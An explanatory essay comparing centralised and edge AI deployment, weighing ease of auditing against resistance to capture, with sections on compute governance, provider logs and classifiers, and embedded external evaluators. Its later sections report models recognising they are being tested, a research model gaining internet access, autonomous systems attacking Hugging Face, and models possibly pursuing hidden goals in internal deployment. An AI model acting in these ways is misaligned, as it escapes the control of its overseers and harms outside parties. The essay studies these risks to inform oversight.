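# Centralised and edge deployment of AI: ease of auditing and resistance to capture

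## What do centralised and edge deployment mean?

Centralised deployment means running an AI model on servers that one or a few operators control and that users reach over a network. Edge deployment means running a model on or near the user's own equipment, such as a phone, a laptop, a vehicle or an office server. Most people have so far encountered large models through centralised chatbots, but by mid-2026 chip makers, PC makers and Apple were moving some of the work onto local machines, as Mitchell described in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (2026).

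Where an AI model runs and who controls it are separate questions, but a common argument in AI policy confuses them when comparing centralised and edge deployment. According to this argument, an operator that handles every request on its own servers can monitor how people use a model and can let inspectors in, but whoever takes over that operator takes over the whole system. When models run on millions of private machines, nobody can take over the whole system this way, and for much the same reason nobody can easily see how people use them. Following a single request helps to distinguish where the computation happens from who controls the model.

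### One request, in the cloud and on a laptop

Suppose a tenant pastes a rental contract into a cloud chatbot and asks for a summary. The app sends the text to a data centre, where the operator's software puts instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it. Users do not normally see these instructions, which might set a tone or rule out legal advice. A filter may check the text for signs of misuse before the model runs.

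The model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The weights don't change during this process, called inference, so the model does not learn the contract by summarising it, though the operator may keep the text and train a later model on it.

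Because the operator runs the system, it can see all inputs and outputs by default, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). It doesn't have to keep them. Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring, in which software flags or blocks a request as it passes through, from activity logs, which someone can search months later. They note that some cloud companies offer business customers the monitoring without the logs.

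The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy that customers agree to. Only the training changes the model's weights. The safeguards are part of the safety stack, the separate software that an operator runs around a model, and the policy is a contract.

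Now the tenant tries the same thing without the cloud. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also publishes gpt-oss, a set of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The tenant gets the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and runs them with a program like Ollama or llama.cpp. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger one needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. Inference still works token by token, but the contract never has to leave the laptop, and no remote operator adds instructions, filters the reply or keeps a log.

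Anyone who downloads OpenAI's gpt-oss weights gets the model without the safeguards OpenAI runs around its own products. OpenAI published the *gpt-oss model card* rather than the more usual "system card" because other people will build the systems around these weights, and some of them will have to add their own safeguards to match OpenAI's. The card also warns that a determined attacker could retrain the weights to get past the model's refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

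The difference between the cloud chatbot and the laptop grows over time. The chatbot's operator can replace its weights overnight, reword its instructions or tighten a filter, and the tenant may not notice because the interface looks the same. The file on the laptop doesn't change until somebody replaces it. An update channel is any route by which someone can change a model, its instructions or its filters after deployment. A cloud service always has one, and a laptop may have one too, for instance if the program that runs the model updates itself.

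### Location and control

Edge hardware can run under quite central control. *Wactorz* (2026) presents software for running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) on small devices. A main machine stores every model by name and version, and sends each device only the models its agents need. Before an agent starts, the device checks each model file against a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. The main machine also records which version of each model is "active" and which is "shadow", meaning a candidate that runs on the same inputs but whose outputs nobody acts on. All the inference can therefore happen at the edge while the choice of model stays in one place. How concerning this is depends on who owns the main machine, which in a factory may well be the firm that owns the devices.

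Conversely, a developer can lack access to a model that runs on large servers. Since March 2025, the US Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) has run Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, which use large servers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back-door access to the model there and no direct view of how the department uses it. A limited safeguard gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. The usage policy binds the department only as a contract.

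Control can also be divided between a model's maker and its host. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each maker delivers its model and AWS copies it into accounts that the maker cannot enter, so the maker sees neither prompts nor logs. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires human review of use as a condition of access to its recent Claude Fable models, and AWS does the reviewing. AWS may keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, but Anthropic receives none of this data.

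Moving a model to different premises need not change any of this. Apple runs the larger models behind its phone assistant in a system called Private Cloud Compute. The system uses remote attestation (signed statements from hardware about the software it is running) to let a phone check a server before sending it data. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the system to Google's data centres, on Nvidia and Intel chips, under the same core requirements, including that nobody, not even staff, gets privileged access to a running server.

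Building its own software around another company's model does not by itself give a customer control. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) considers an armed force that connects its workflow directly to a provider's stack. The force may get some of the logs, but the provider still controls the pace of updates, what the model refuses and how the acceptable-use rules are interpreted. The paper proposes that the state own the layer that authorises actions and keep the outside model behind that layer, where it can be replaced.

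### Six arrangements

The table splits control into four powers and shows who usually has each one in six arrangements, though the details depend on the contract.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can change the system | Who sees its use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service, such as a public chatbot | The provider | The provider, at any time | The provider, as far as it monitors or keeps logs | The provider, for one account or for everyone |
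| Provider's model inside a customer's closed cloud, such as Claude Gov | The customer or its cloud contractor | The provider makes new versions; the customer decides whether to install them | The customer, and the contractor where the contract allows | The customer or contractor; the provider can only withhold later versions |
| Attested private cloud, such as Apple's | The vendor, on its own or another firm's servers | The vendor, in a way that outsiders can check | By design, only the user | The vendor, or the firm that owns the servers |
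| Vendor-controlled model on a phone | The phone stores them; the vendor chooses them | The vendor, through software updates | The user; the vendor only if the software reports back | The user, by switching the feature off; the vendor, by an update |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The renter, like anyone else who downloads them | The renter | The renter; the cloud company sees the account and the amount of computing | The renter, or the cloud company by ending the rental |
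| Open-weight model on the user's machine | The user, like anyone else who downloads them | The user | The user | The user |

A single product can fall under several of these headings. On an Apple phone, a simple request may stay on the device and a harder one may go to Private Cloud Compute. Mitchell notes that the system, not the user, decides where each request goes. It is therefore safer to classify deployment by where each request is processed than by product.

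"Holding" the weights means less on the phone than on the laptop, because the phone's owner has the file but did not choose it. Owning the phone still matters. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* contrasts ordinary cloud services with Apple's own devices, where it says users control the hardware and Apple keeps no privileged access. It gives the example that Apple cannot disable or guess an iPhone's passcode. That claim is about access to the owner's data, not the power to replace the model.

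The rented server is the least obvious entry in the table, because the cloud company controls it and the model's developer does not. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised computing, which is typically housed in central clusters and costs more than most people can afford. According to the paper, this gives governments a place to intervene, whereas a peer-to-peer network would spread the work across many strangers' machines and no obvious party could shut it down. The table does not cover such networks.

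### Audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. The work can be verification, which confirms a particular claim, or evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation. For the most advanced models, the paper reserves the word "audit" for work done by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. In looser use, the word also covers a company's checks on itself. People who claim that central systems are "easier to audit" usually don't specify what the auditor would examine.

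An auditor can examine at least four things. A model audit examines the weights and the behaviour they produce, for example by testing whether a model will help to write malware. Some of this is possible with black-box access, which only lets the auditor send queries and read replies. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal workings. The second thing an auditor can examine is the instructions and filters around the model, which can change while the weights stay the same. The third is use, meaning what people ask for and what they do with the answers. The fourth is the identity of the users, as when a cloud company checks who a customer is before renting out a large cluster. A use audit examines use or identity through logs, account records or monitoring. Chan and colleagues describe a similar idea, "visibility", by which they mean information about where, why,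 how and by whom AI agents are used.

Being able to audit one part of an AI system does not make the other parts auditable. Apple lets outsiders inspect the server software of Private Cloud Compute, but Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that outsiders cannot independently analyse the accuracy or bias of the model it runs.

It also matters who does the auditing:

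- The provider can review its own logs.
- A customer can test a model before installing it, an opportunity that the Pentagon has with Claude according to the court filing that Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).
- A regulator or another state body can examine a model before release, as the UK's AI Security Institute does by agreement with developers.
- Outsiders range from academics working uninvited, like Dittmar and colleagues, to firms that the company hires, like Ernst & Young, which appears as auditor in the report that Apple (2026) published on its controls over the provisioning of Private Cloud Compute.

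Brundage and colleagues note that companies have the access needed to audit their own systems but also a conflict of interest, while outside auditors may not have that conflict but often lack the access. Any auditor's findings may also become misleading within days or weeks if someone updates the system.

### Capture

Capture means that one party gains control of an AI system, or of its overseer, and uses it for that party's own ends rather than for the people it should serve. The owner of a system can do this. Chan and colleagues, for example, imagine agents that subtly favour their developer, much as large online platforms favour their own products. An insider, such as an employee, can do it by rewriting a chatbot's instructions without permission. A state can do it by forcing the operator to spy on users, and an attacker can do it by stealing the passwords to the update channel and sending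 out altered weights.

The supplier is the easiest of these parties to overlook. A customer that runs a model on its own premises may still depend on the firm that made it. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that US government lawyers argued Anthropic might disrupt military operations by cutting off Claude or pushing harmful updates. Anthropic answered that it had no switch for cutting off Claude and could supply updates only with the government's approval.

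The definition of capture depends on a judgement about whom a system should serve, and people will disagree about that. A provider may regard a filter as a safeguard for the public, while its customer regards the same filter as a way for the provider to overrule them. One party's control of a system is capture only if that party has also turned the system against those with a proper claim on it.

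Regulatory capture is an older idea, in which an industry captures its regulator. In the economist George Stigler's classic version, "regulation is acquired by the industry" as a rule and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, that keep rivals out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Stigler's version to large technology firms. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. They also include cases where firms get rules weakened or prevented. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI companies' hold over both regulation and the public narrative about it.

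A company can capture its regulator, and an attacker can capture a model. Either can happen without the other, but they can also overlap. Chan and colleagues describe a world in which banks and websites accept AI agents only from certified operators. If those operators had captured the body that certifies them, users would have to rely on systems that log far too much about them, and running a model at home would not let them avoid this.

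## Why might easier auditing bring easier capture?

To examine an AI service, an inspector needs a place from which to see what the system is doing and, if something is wrong, to stop it. Somebody who wants to take the service over needs the same place. The argument that easier auditing brings easier capture starts from this overlap:

1. The most capable AI runs on large concentrations of computers, which outsiders can find, measure and shut down.
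2. Whoever commands those computers, or can give orders to the people who do, can see how others use AI and can stop them.
3. These powers work as well for someone who has seized the position as for a legitimate auditor.
4. If models run on millions of private machines instead, nobody commands enough of them to have such powers.
5. Dispersal therefore protects people from capture and, by the same step, blinds the auditor.

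The parts of this argument come from different authors, some of whom wanted more central control and some less.

### Central access

An early version appears in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which suggests studying "central access licensing", meaning centralised deployment under terms and conditions. Companies already sold image recognition this way at the time, and public chatbots work this way now. The operator could limit how fast anyone used the service, which might prevent some large-scale attacks. It could also make each request costly enough that automated spear phishing (sending fraudulent messages tailored to each victim) was no longer profitable. If the terms banned malicious use, the operator would have clear grounds for legal action.

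Brundage, Avin and colleagues saw that this would also put the operator in a good position to misuse AI, either as a matter of policy or through an insider acting alone. Someone could also build a backdoor into a model, a hidden weakness that users know nothing about. Some people at the workshop thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The report notes their view but covers only direct malicious use, leaving out what it calls systemic threats. It therefore recommends research into central access without weighing the main drawback in detail.

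The questions it leaves for that research include how a provider can tell whether a user is malicious, and how a user can tell whether a provider is. A provider can at least look through its logs, but users have no comparable record of the provider. This imbalance is a large part of what worries critics of central control.

The authors also doubted that central access would last. An attacker might reconstruct a model by sending it enough queries, and more people would be able to build the capability themselves as computing power, data and expertise spread.

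### Control through computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest defence of the claim that outsiders can find, measure and stop large AI systems. They conclude that computing power is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, whereas anyone who has a model file can copy it. Large-scale training or deployment is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Few companies make the equipment. When the paper came out, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML could build.

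Rules about data-centre AI chips would not affect most computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

A regulator with control over computing power could use that control in three ways. It could see who is developing and deploying advanced AI, for example by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. It could steer computing power towards projects it considers beneficial. It could also enforce rules, perhaps with chips that will not start a job until the right parties have signed it cryptographically.

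The paper also warns that a remote kill switch, though meant as a safeguard, creates a security risk because an attacker might learn to operate it. A central record of who is computing what would attract thieves. Companies might try to capture the regulator, and the paper cites historical work on how centralised power has suppressed dissent and led to poor economic decisions. In 2024, it noted that existing computing providers did not seem to be using their position for political ends, but said they might in future.

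They also accept that dispersal weakens oversight. Running one copy of a model takes relatively little computing power, so it is extremely difficult to find every machine that runs one. They expect phones to do a large amount of inference and do not expect any single actor to control most of it. This is one reason they would regulate the development of the most advanced models as well as their deployment, since a training run is much easier to find than a copy.

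They would exempt consumer-scale computing from most controls to protect privacy and limit the concentration of power. They admit that many capabilities, including risky ones, will then become available on hardware that nobody governs. They propose using the large, governable computers to develop defences before that happens.

### Defence without a centre

Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, a blockchain that many computers maintain together without a central owner, argued for dispersal in a late 2023 essay. He argued that an emperor could not watch everyone and had to rely on local officials, who carried out orders imperfectly, so people kept some practical freedom even under a bad ruler. AI could do both the watching and the administering. OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees at the time, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let an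 elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. Robot soldiers would remove another check on rulers, because they would not refuse orders as people sometimes have. Later work on AI-enabled coups is based on much the same fear.

His alternative, which he calls d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. His examples include faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure operating systems and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are entitled to something without revealing who they are. If an attack does less damage, society has less need to watch everybody who might attempt one. That would ease the trade-off, because losing the auditor's view would do less harm.

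Buterin also ran nine small, informal online polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise highly advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years for it. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls are weak evidence about public opinion, but they illustrate the practical difficulty that supporters of central control face in naming somebody people would trust with it.

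Buterin is less confident that dispersal would last without help. Ethereum's developers want no single program to run most of the network, and the share of the most popular one, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%. He credits deliberate, coordinated effort for this, not the market. He thinks the problem could be much worse with AI, because a self-improving system might get so far ahead that nothing could restore the balance.

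Buterin has himself proposed using central control points. Jaupi reports in *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks* that Buterin suggested a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing, which could only work if someone can find the large data centres and make them comply. His disagreement with Sastry and colleagues is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both want to leave small machines alone, build up society's defences and intervene in industrial computing. They differ more over how far to trust whoever intervenes.

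### The two cases at their strongest

The best argument for concentration is that some harms require only one copy of a model. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. The design could spread anywhere from even a small deployment, so a regulator who watched only the biggest or most sensitive deployments might miss it. Fines and lawsuits are little use against a harm so large that nobody could pay for it, so society has to prevent it in advance. An operator with central servers can refuse a request for such a design and look for similar requests, which nobody can do for copies on private machines.

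AI may also become concentrated whether or not anyone centralises it for the sake of auditing. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI becomes more capable with more computing, data and power, so the strongest systems are moving into ever larger data centres. The essay warns that concentration of power, in the hands of a few organisations or of the AI itself, could be the "default path". If so, refusing to set up central oversight would not disperse the strongest systems and would leave their owners unsupervised.

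Cheaper computing only partly changes this. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which falls every year, from the cost of reaching the frontier, which rises. Private machines can therefore gain any particular capability after a delay, while the newest capabilities remain in data centres. Central auditing could then give people time to prepare for a capability, but could not contain it permanently.

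The best argument for dispersal is that centralisation could lead to mistakes nobody can undo. When one person misuses a model, the police, the courts and other users of AI can still respond. But a party that captures the central system may also control the means of response, including the logs of what it did. Legal limits on an auditor may hold for years and then fail under a new government or owner, with the monitoring equipment still in place. Dispersal doesn't require anyone to predict who will be in charge later.

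This argument is weakest where harm could come quickly. Buterin's optimism draws on problems such as London's smog and the damaged ozone layer, which people fixed after the harm had become obvious. A single bad enough pandemic might not leave a second chance. Anyone who favours dispersing the most dangerous capabilities therefore has to show that defences would be ready before an attack, and for biology at least, that seems a lot to assume.

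The trade-off between ease of auditing and resistance to capture is less rigid than both cases suggest, because they tend to treat the ability to see what is happening and the ability to stop it as the same thing. Finding a data centre reveals roughly how much computing power somebody has, but not what users ask, and a thief could not use a stolen register of data centres to alter a model's answers. A complete archive of conversations would be far more useful to a captor, for surveillance, and control of the update channel would be more useful still. The argument that easier auditing brings easier capture hardly applies to model audits, because an auditor can test a model without seeing anything about its users, and anyone with suitable hardware can do so if the weights are public. It applies best to audits of use, especially when auditors can intervene as well as look.

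### A numerical model of capture

A simple calculation shows how much protection dispersal might give. The numbers in this model, and in the model of auditing that follows, are invented to illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate any real risk.

Suppose one operator runs all the AI in a country, and someone who tries to take it over has a 10% chance of gaining control of all of it.

Now suppose that five operators share the same work equally, and that the would-be captor must win at least three of them to control the country's AI. The captor attacks all five, and each attack independently has a 0.1 chance of success. There are ten ways to win exactly three, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081, for a total of 0.0081. Winning exactly four adds 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, and winning all five adds 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The sum is 0.00856, which is less than a tenth of the risk with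 one operator.

Next, suppose that all five operators install updates from one supplier, and that the captor has a separate 0.05 chance of seizing this shared channel, which would give it control of all five. The chance of losing control becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or about 0.058, so more than half of the protection is lost. If the chance of seizing the channel rose to about 0.092, five operators would be no safer than one.

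| Invented case | Chance that the captor controls the country's AI | Chance that the captor wins at least one operator | Expected share of AI captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five independent operators | 0.86% | 41% | 10% |
| Five operators with a shared update channel | 5.8% | 44% | 14.5% |
| Five independent operators, each twice as easy to capture | 5.8% | 67% | 20% |

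If a single operator runs all of a country's AI and has a 10% chance of being captured, the average loss is 10% of the country's AI. The average loss is the same with five independent operators that each have a 10% chance of being captured. Dividing the AI among them makes total capture much less likely but partial capture much more likely.

Whether dispersal helps depends on the harm. If the damage is proportional to the number of people whose AI serves the captor, dispersal does not reduce it on average. Dispersal helps a great deal if controlling most of the country's AI would let the captor prevent anyone from undoing the takeover. If one captured system is enough to do all the damage, as in the pathogen example, five operators are worse than one, because the captor has a 41% chance of capturing at least one of them.

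Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A government that can legally compel one operator can probably compel the other four under the same law. A hacker who finds a flaw in one company's software will try it on the rest. Competitors may also rent servers from the same cloud company or build on the same model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that failures of important institutions may be correlated when those institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

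The number of machines is a poor guide to independence. In this model, a hundred million phones that install one vendor's updates count as a single operator. A small operator may also be unable to afford the security of a large one. The bottom row of the table assumes that each of the five operators has a 0.2 chance of being captured, which alone reduces protection as much as the shared update channel does.

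### A numerical model of use audits

The capture model does not include the effect of dispersal on auditing. Suppose people try to misuse AI 1,000 times in a year, 900 times on monitored servers and 100 times on private machines. If monitoring detects 80% of the attempts on the servers and nobody detects those on private machines, auditors learn of 720 attempts.

If half of the 900 misuse attempts on the servers move to private machines, monitoring detects 360 of the remaining 450. The operator could still truthfully report that it detects 80% of misuse on its service, but auditors now learn of only 36% of all 1,000 attempts.

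The main uncertainty is how many people would move. That depends on whether a model they can run privately is good enough for their purposes, and on how much trouble and expense moving involves. Stricter monitoring could itself drive people away. But some might give up when the convenient service refuses them, which would reduce misuse without increasing detections.

The number of attempts detected also depends on who leaves. The figure of 360 assumes that those who leave are typical. If monitoring would have caught everyone who leaves, detections fall to 270. But monitoring was already missing 180 of the 900 attempts, and if the people behind those 180 are the careful ones and all of them leave, auditors still learn of 450 attempts. That would look like a better result than 360, even though auditors could no longer see the most skilful misusers at all.

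Finally, the calculation assumes that the auditor is honest. Suppose that a single operator does all the monitoring, has the 0.1 chance of capture from the earlier model, and reports nothing once captured. The expected number of useful detections, before anyone moves, falls from 720 to 648. A captured operator may also do worse than stay silent. It could turn the same monitoring on journalists or political opponents, and would learn more about them if the monitoring was more thorough.

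If five independent operators each monitored a fifth of the traffic, the expected number would still be 648, but the chance of losing all the monitoring at once would drop from one in ten to one in 100,000. Nobody would have to move to a private machine to get this protection. But the five operators would have to monitor equally well, since people who wanted to misuse AI would soon find the least strict one.

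## Who can audit AI on central servers, and what can they see?

The company that runs an AI service sees far more of how people use it than anyone else does. Outside evaluators may learn more about the models and how the company behaves if the company gives them access. Customers and independent researchers can do little more than send queries and study the replies.

### Providers

A provider begins with its logs, which contain prompts, replies and times, and its account records, which connect them to an email address, a payment card or sometimes an identity document. Each is much less useful without the other. A company's security staff and a criminal might use identical wording to ask for weaknesses in the company's network. The account's history, or other accounts that share its payment card, may show which of them sent the request.

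These records do not last long. Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026 in *Beyond Training*, a survey of tools for governing AI models while they run. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google's cloud service has a standard 90-day tier of abuse monitoring and a 60-day tier for certain powerful models. An investigator who hears about an attack six months later may find that the ordinary logs are gone.

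Nobody can read millions of conversations, so providers use classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse. When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. It will flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct. A person or another program then has to separate the correct alerts from the false ones.

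A classifier also looks only for kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of. Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described in a 2024 paper of the same name, looks for patterns that nobody specified in advance. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a short description of each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a further check removes descriptions that could still identify someone. Analysts then browse the remaining groups, from broad topics to narrow ones.

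When researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. The pattern across accounts revealed the network, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

Clio's rule of dropping small groups protects privacy but also hides rare events, such as a single person asking for help with a pathogen. The privacy depends on Anthropic continuing to apply the rule. While the original conversations remain on its servers, anyone who took over the company could lower the size thresholds or read the conversations directly.

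Providers publish some of the misuse they detect. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. In the same month, OpenAI's report on malicious uses of its models described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but similar posts later appeared online. OpenAI could see the request and ban the user, but it could not see what tools produced the posts.

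Reports like these are good evidence that logs can expose particular operations, but they cannot give the rate of misuse. Providers can count the accounts they have banned, but not the misuse that they missed or that happened elsewhere. They also choose which cases to publish.

The provider can also act on what it sees, by blocking a reply, suspending an account or withdrawing a model from everyone. It can stop its own experiments too. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for part of September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure doesn't include the time that staff or monitoring software might take to notice a problem.

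Monitoring how people use a model matters more when its abilities depend on more than its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways a model can become more capable after its developer finishes testing it. Users can use more computing power for each answer, build software around the model, or give it something the developer lacks, such as classified data. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. No developer can test every such system before release, but it may be able to detect one in use from its logs. Goemans and colleagues also mention that Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched larger reasoning models when given extra computing power, which people can do at home without any provider seeing it.

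### Cloud companies

A cloud company that hosts a model may monitor its use alongside the model's provider or in the provider's place. AWS, for example, reviews the use of Claude Fable on Anthropic's behalf. Ansari finds that the large services all count the tokens in each request and identify the account that sent it. Most can also report which region handled the request, though this shows where it entered the network, not which machine ran it. Some records belong to the customer. Google's service, for example, logs requests to other companies' models, and the replies, in a database table that the customer owns.

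The cloud company knows less about a customer who rents bare machines and runs an open-weight model on them. One proposal is to infer the type of work from which parts of the model each request activates. According to Ansari, none of the four providers offers records of these parts or measures the energy each request uses.

Other proposals would require cloud companies to check their customers, as banks do. Ansari points out that this suits training better than inference. A large training run has one identifiable customer and lasts a long time, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Inspecting each request would also intrude on people's privacy much more than keeping a register of large training runs.

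### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested.

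In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members got company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

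OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation), Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). OpenAI lets them publish independently but can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms vary a good deal between assessors.

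| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | Limits on what they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal information and tools, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
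| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards | OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

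Only the arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what the companies promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

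Talking to staff helps evaluators learn what they have missed. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors, but thinks that it falls short of OpenAI's promise and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

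Transluce has some protection against pressure. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see the findings that the public cannot.

Deeper access has already led to heavier redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under Anthropic's older terms. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold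 confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence for them. Readers would then know roughly how much was missing, but they would have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR does disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

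These evaluators mostly audit models and check how the companies manage their own systems. OpenAI's assessments concentrate on training and internal use. None of the four assessors is tasked with examining how the public uses ChatGPT, so OpenAI remains almost the only auditor of that use.

### Models that never leave the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most capable systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released outside the organisation. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research gets ahead of its competitors, and it may not want to sell them access to that model.

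Internal deployment is the most centralised way to use AI, but outsiders see less of it than of a public chatbot, which customers and journalists can at least try and complain about. In internal deployment, the same organisation builds the model, uses it and monitors its use. Stix and colleagues worry that a model might secretly pursue its own goals while helping to build its successor, and that a company could gain a great deal of economic and political power before anyone outside noticed.

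In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, which strengthened the case for auditing how models are developed. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also see the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. But the companies had to approve what METR disclosed, and any of them could have dropped out without public notice. Transluce will also examine at least one internal-only model at OpenAI, but it cannot publish anything about that part of its work.

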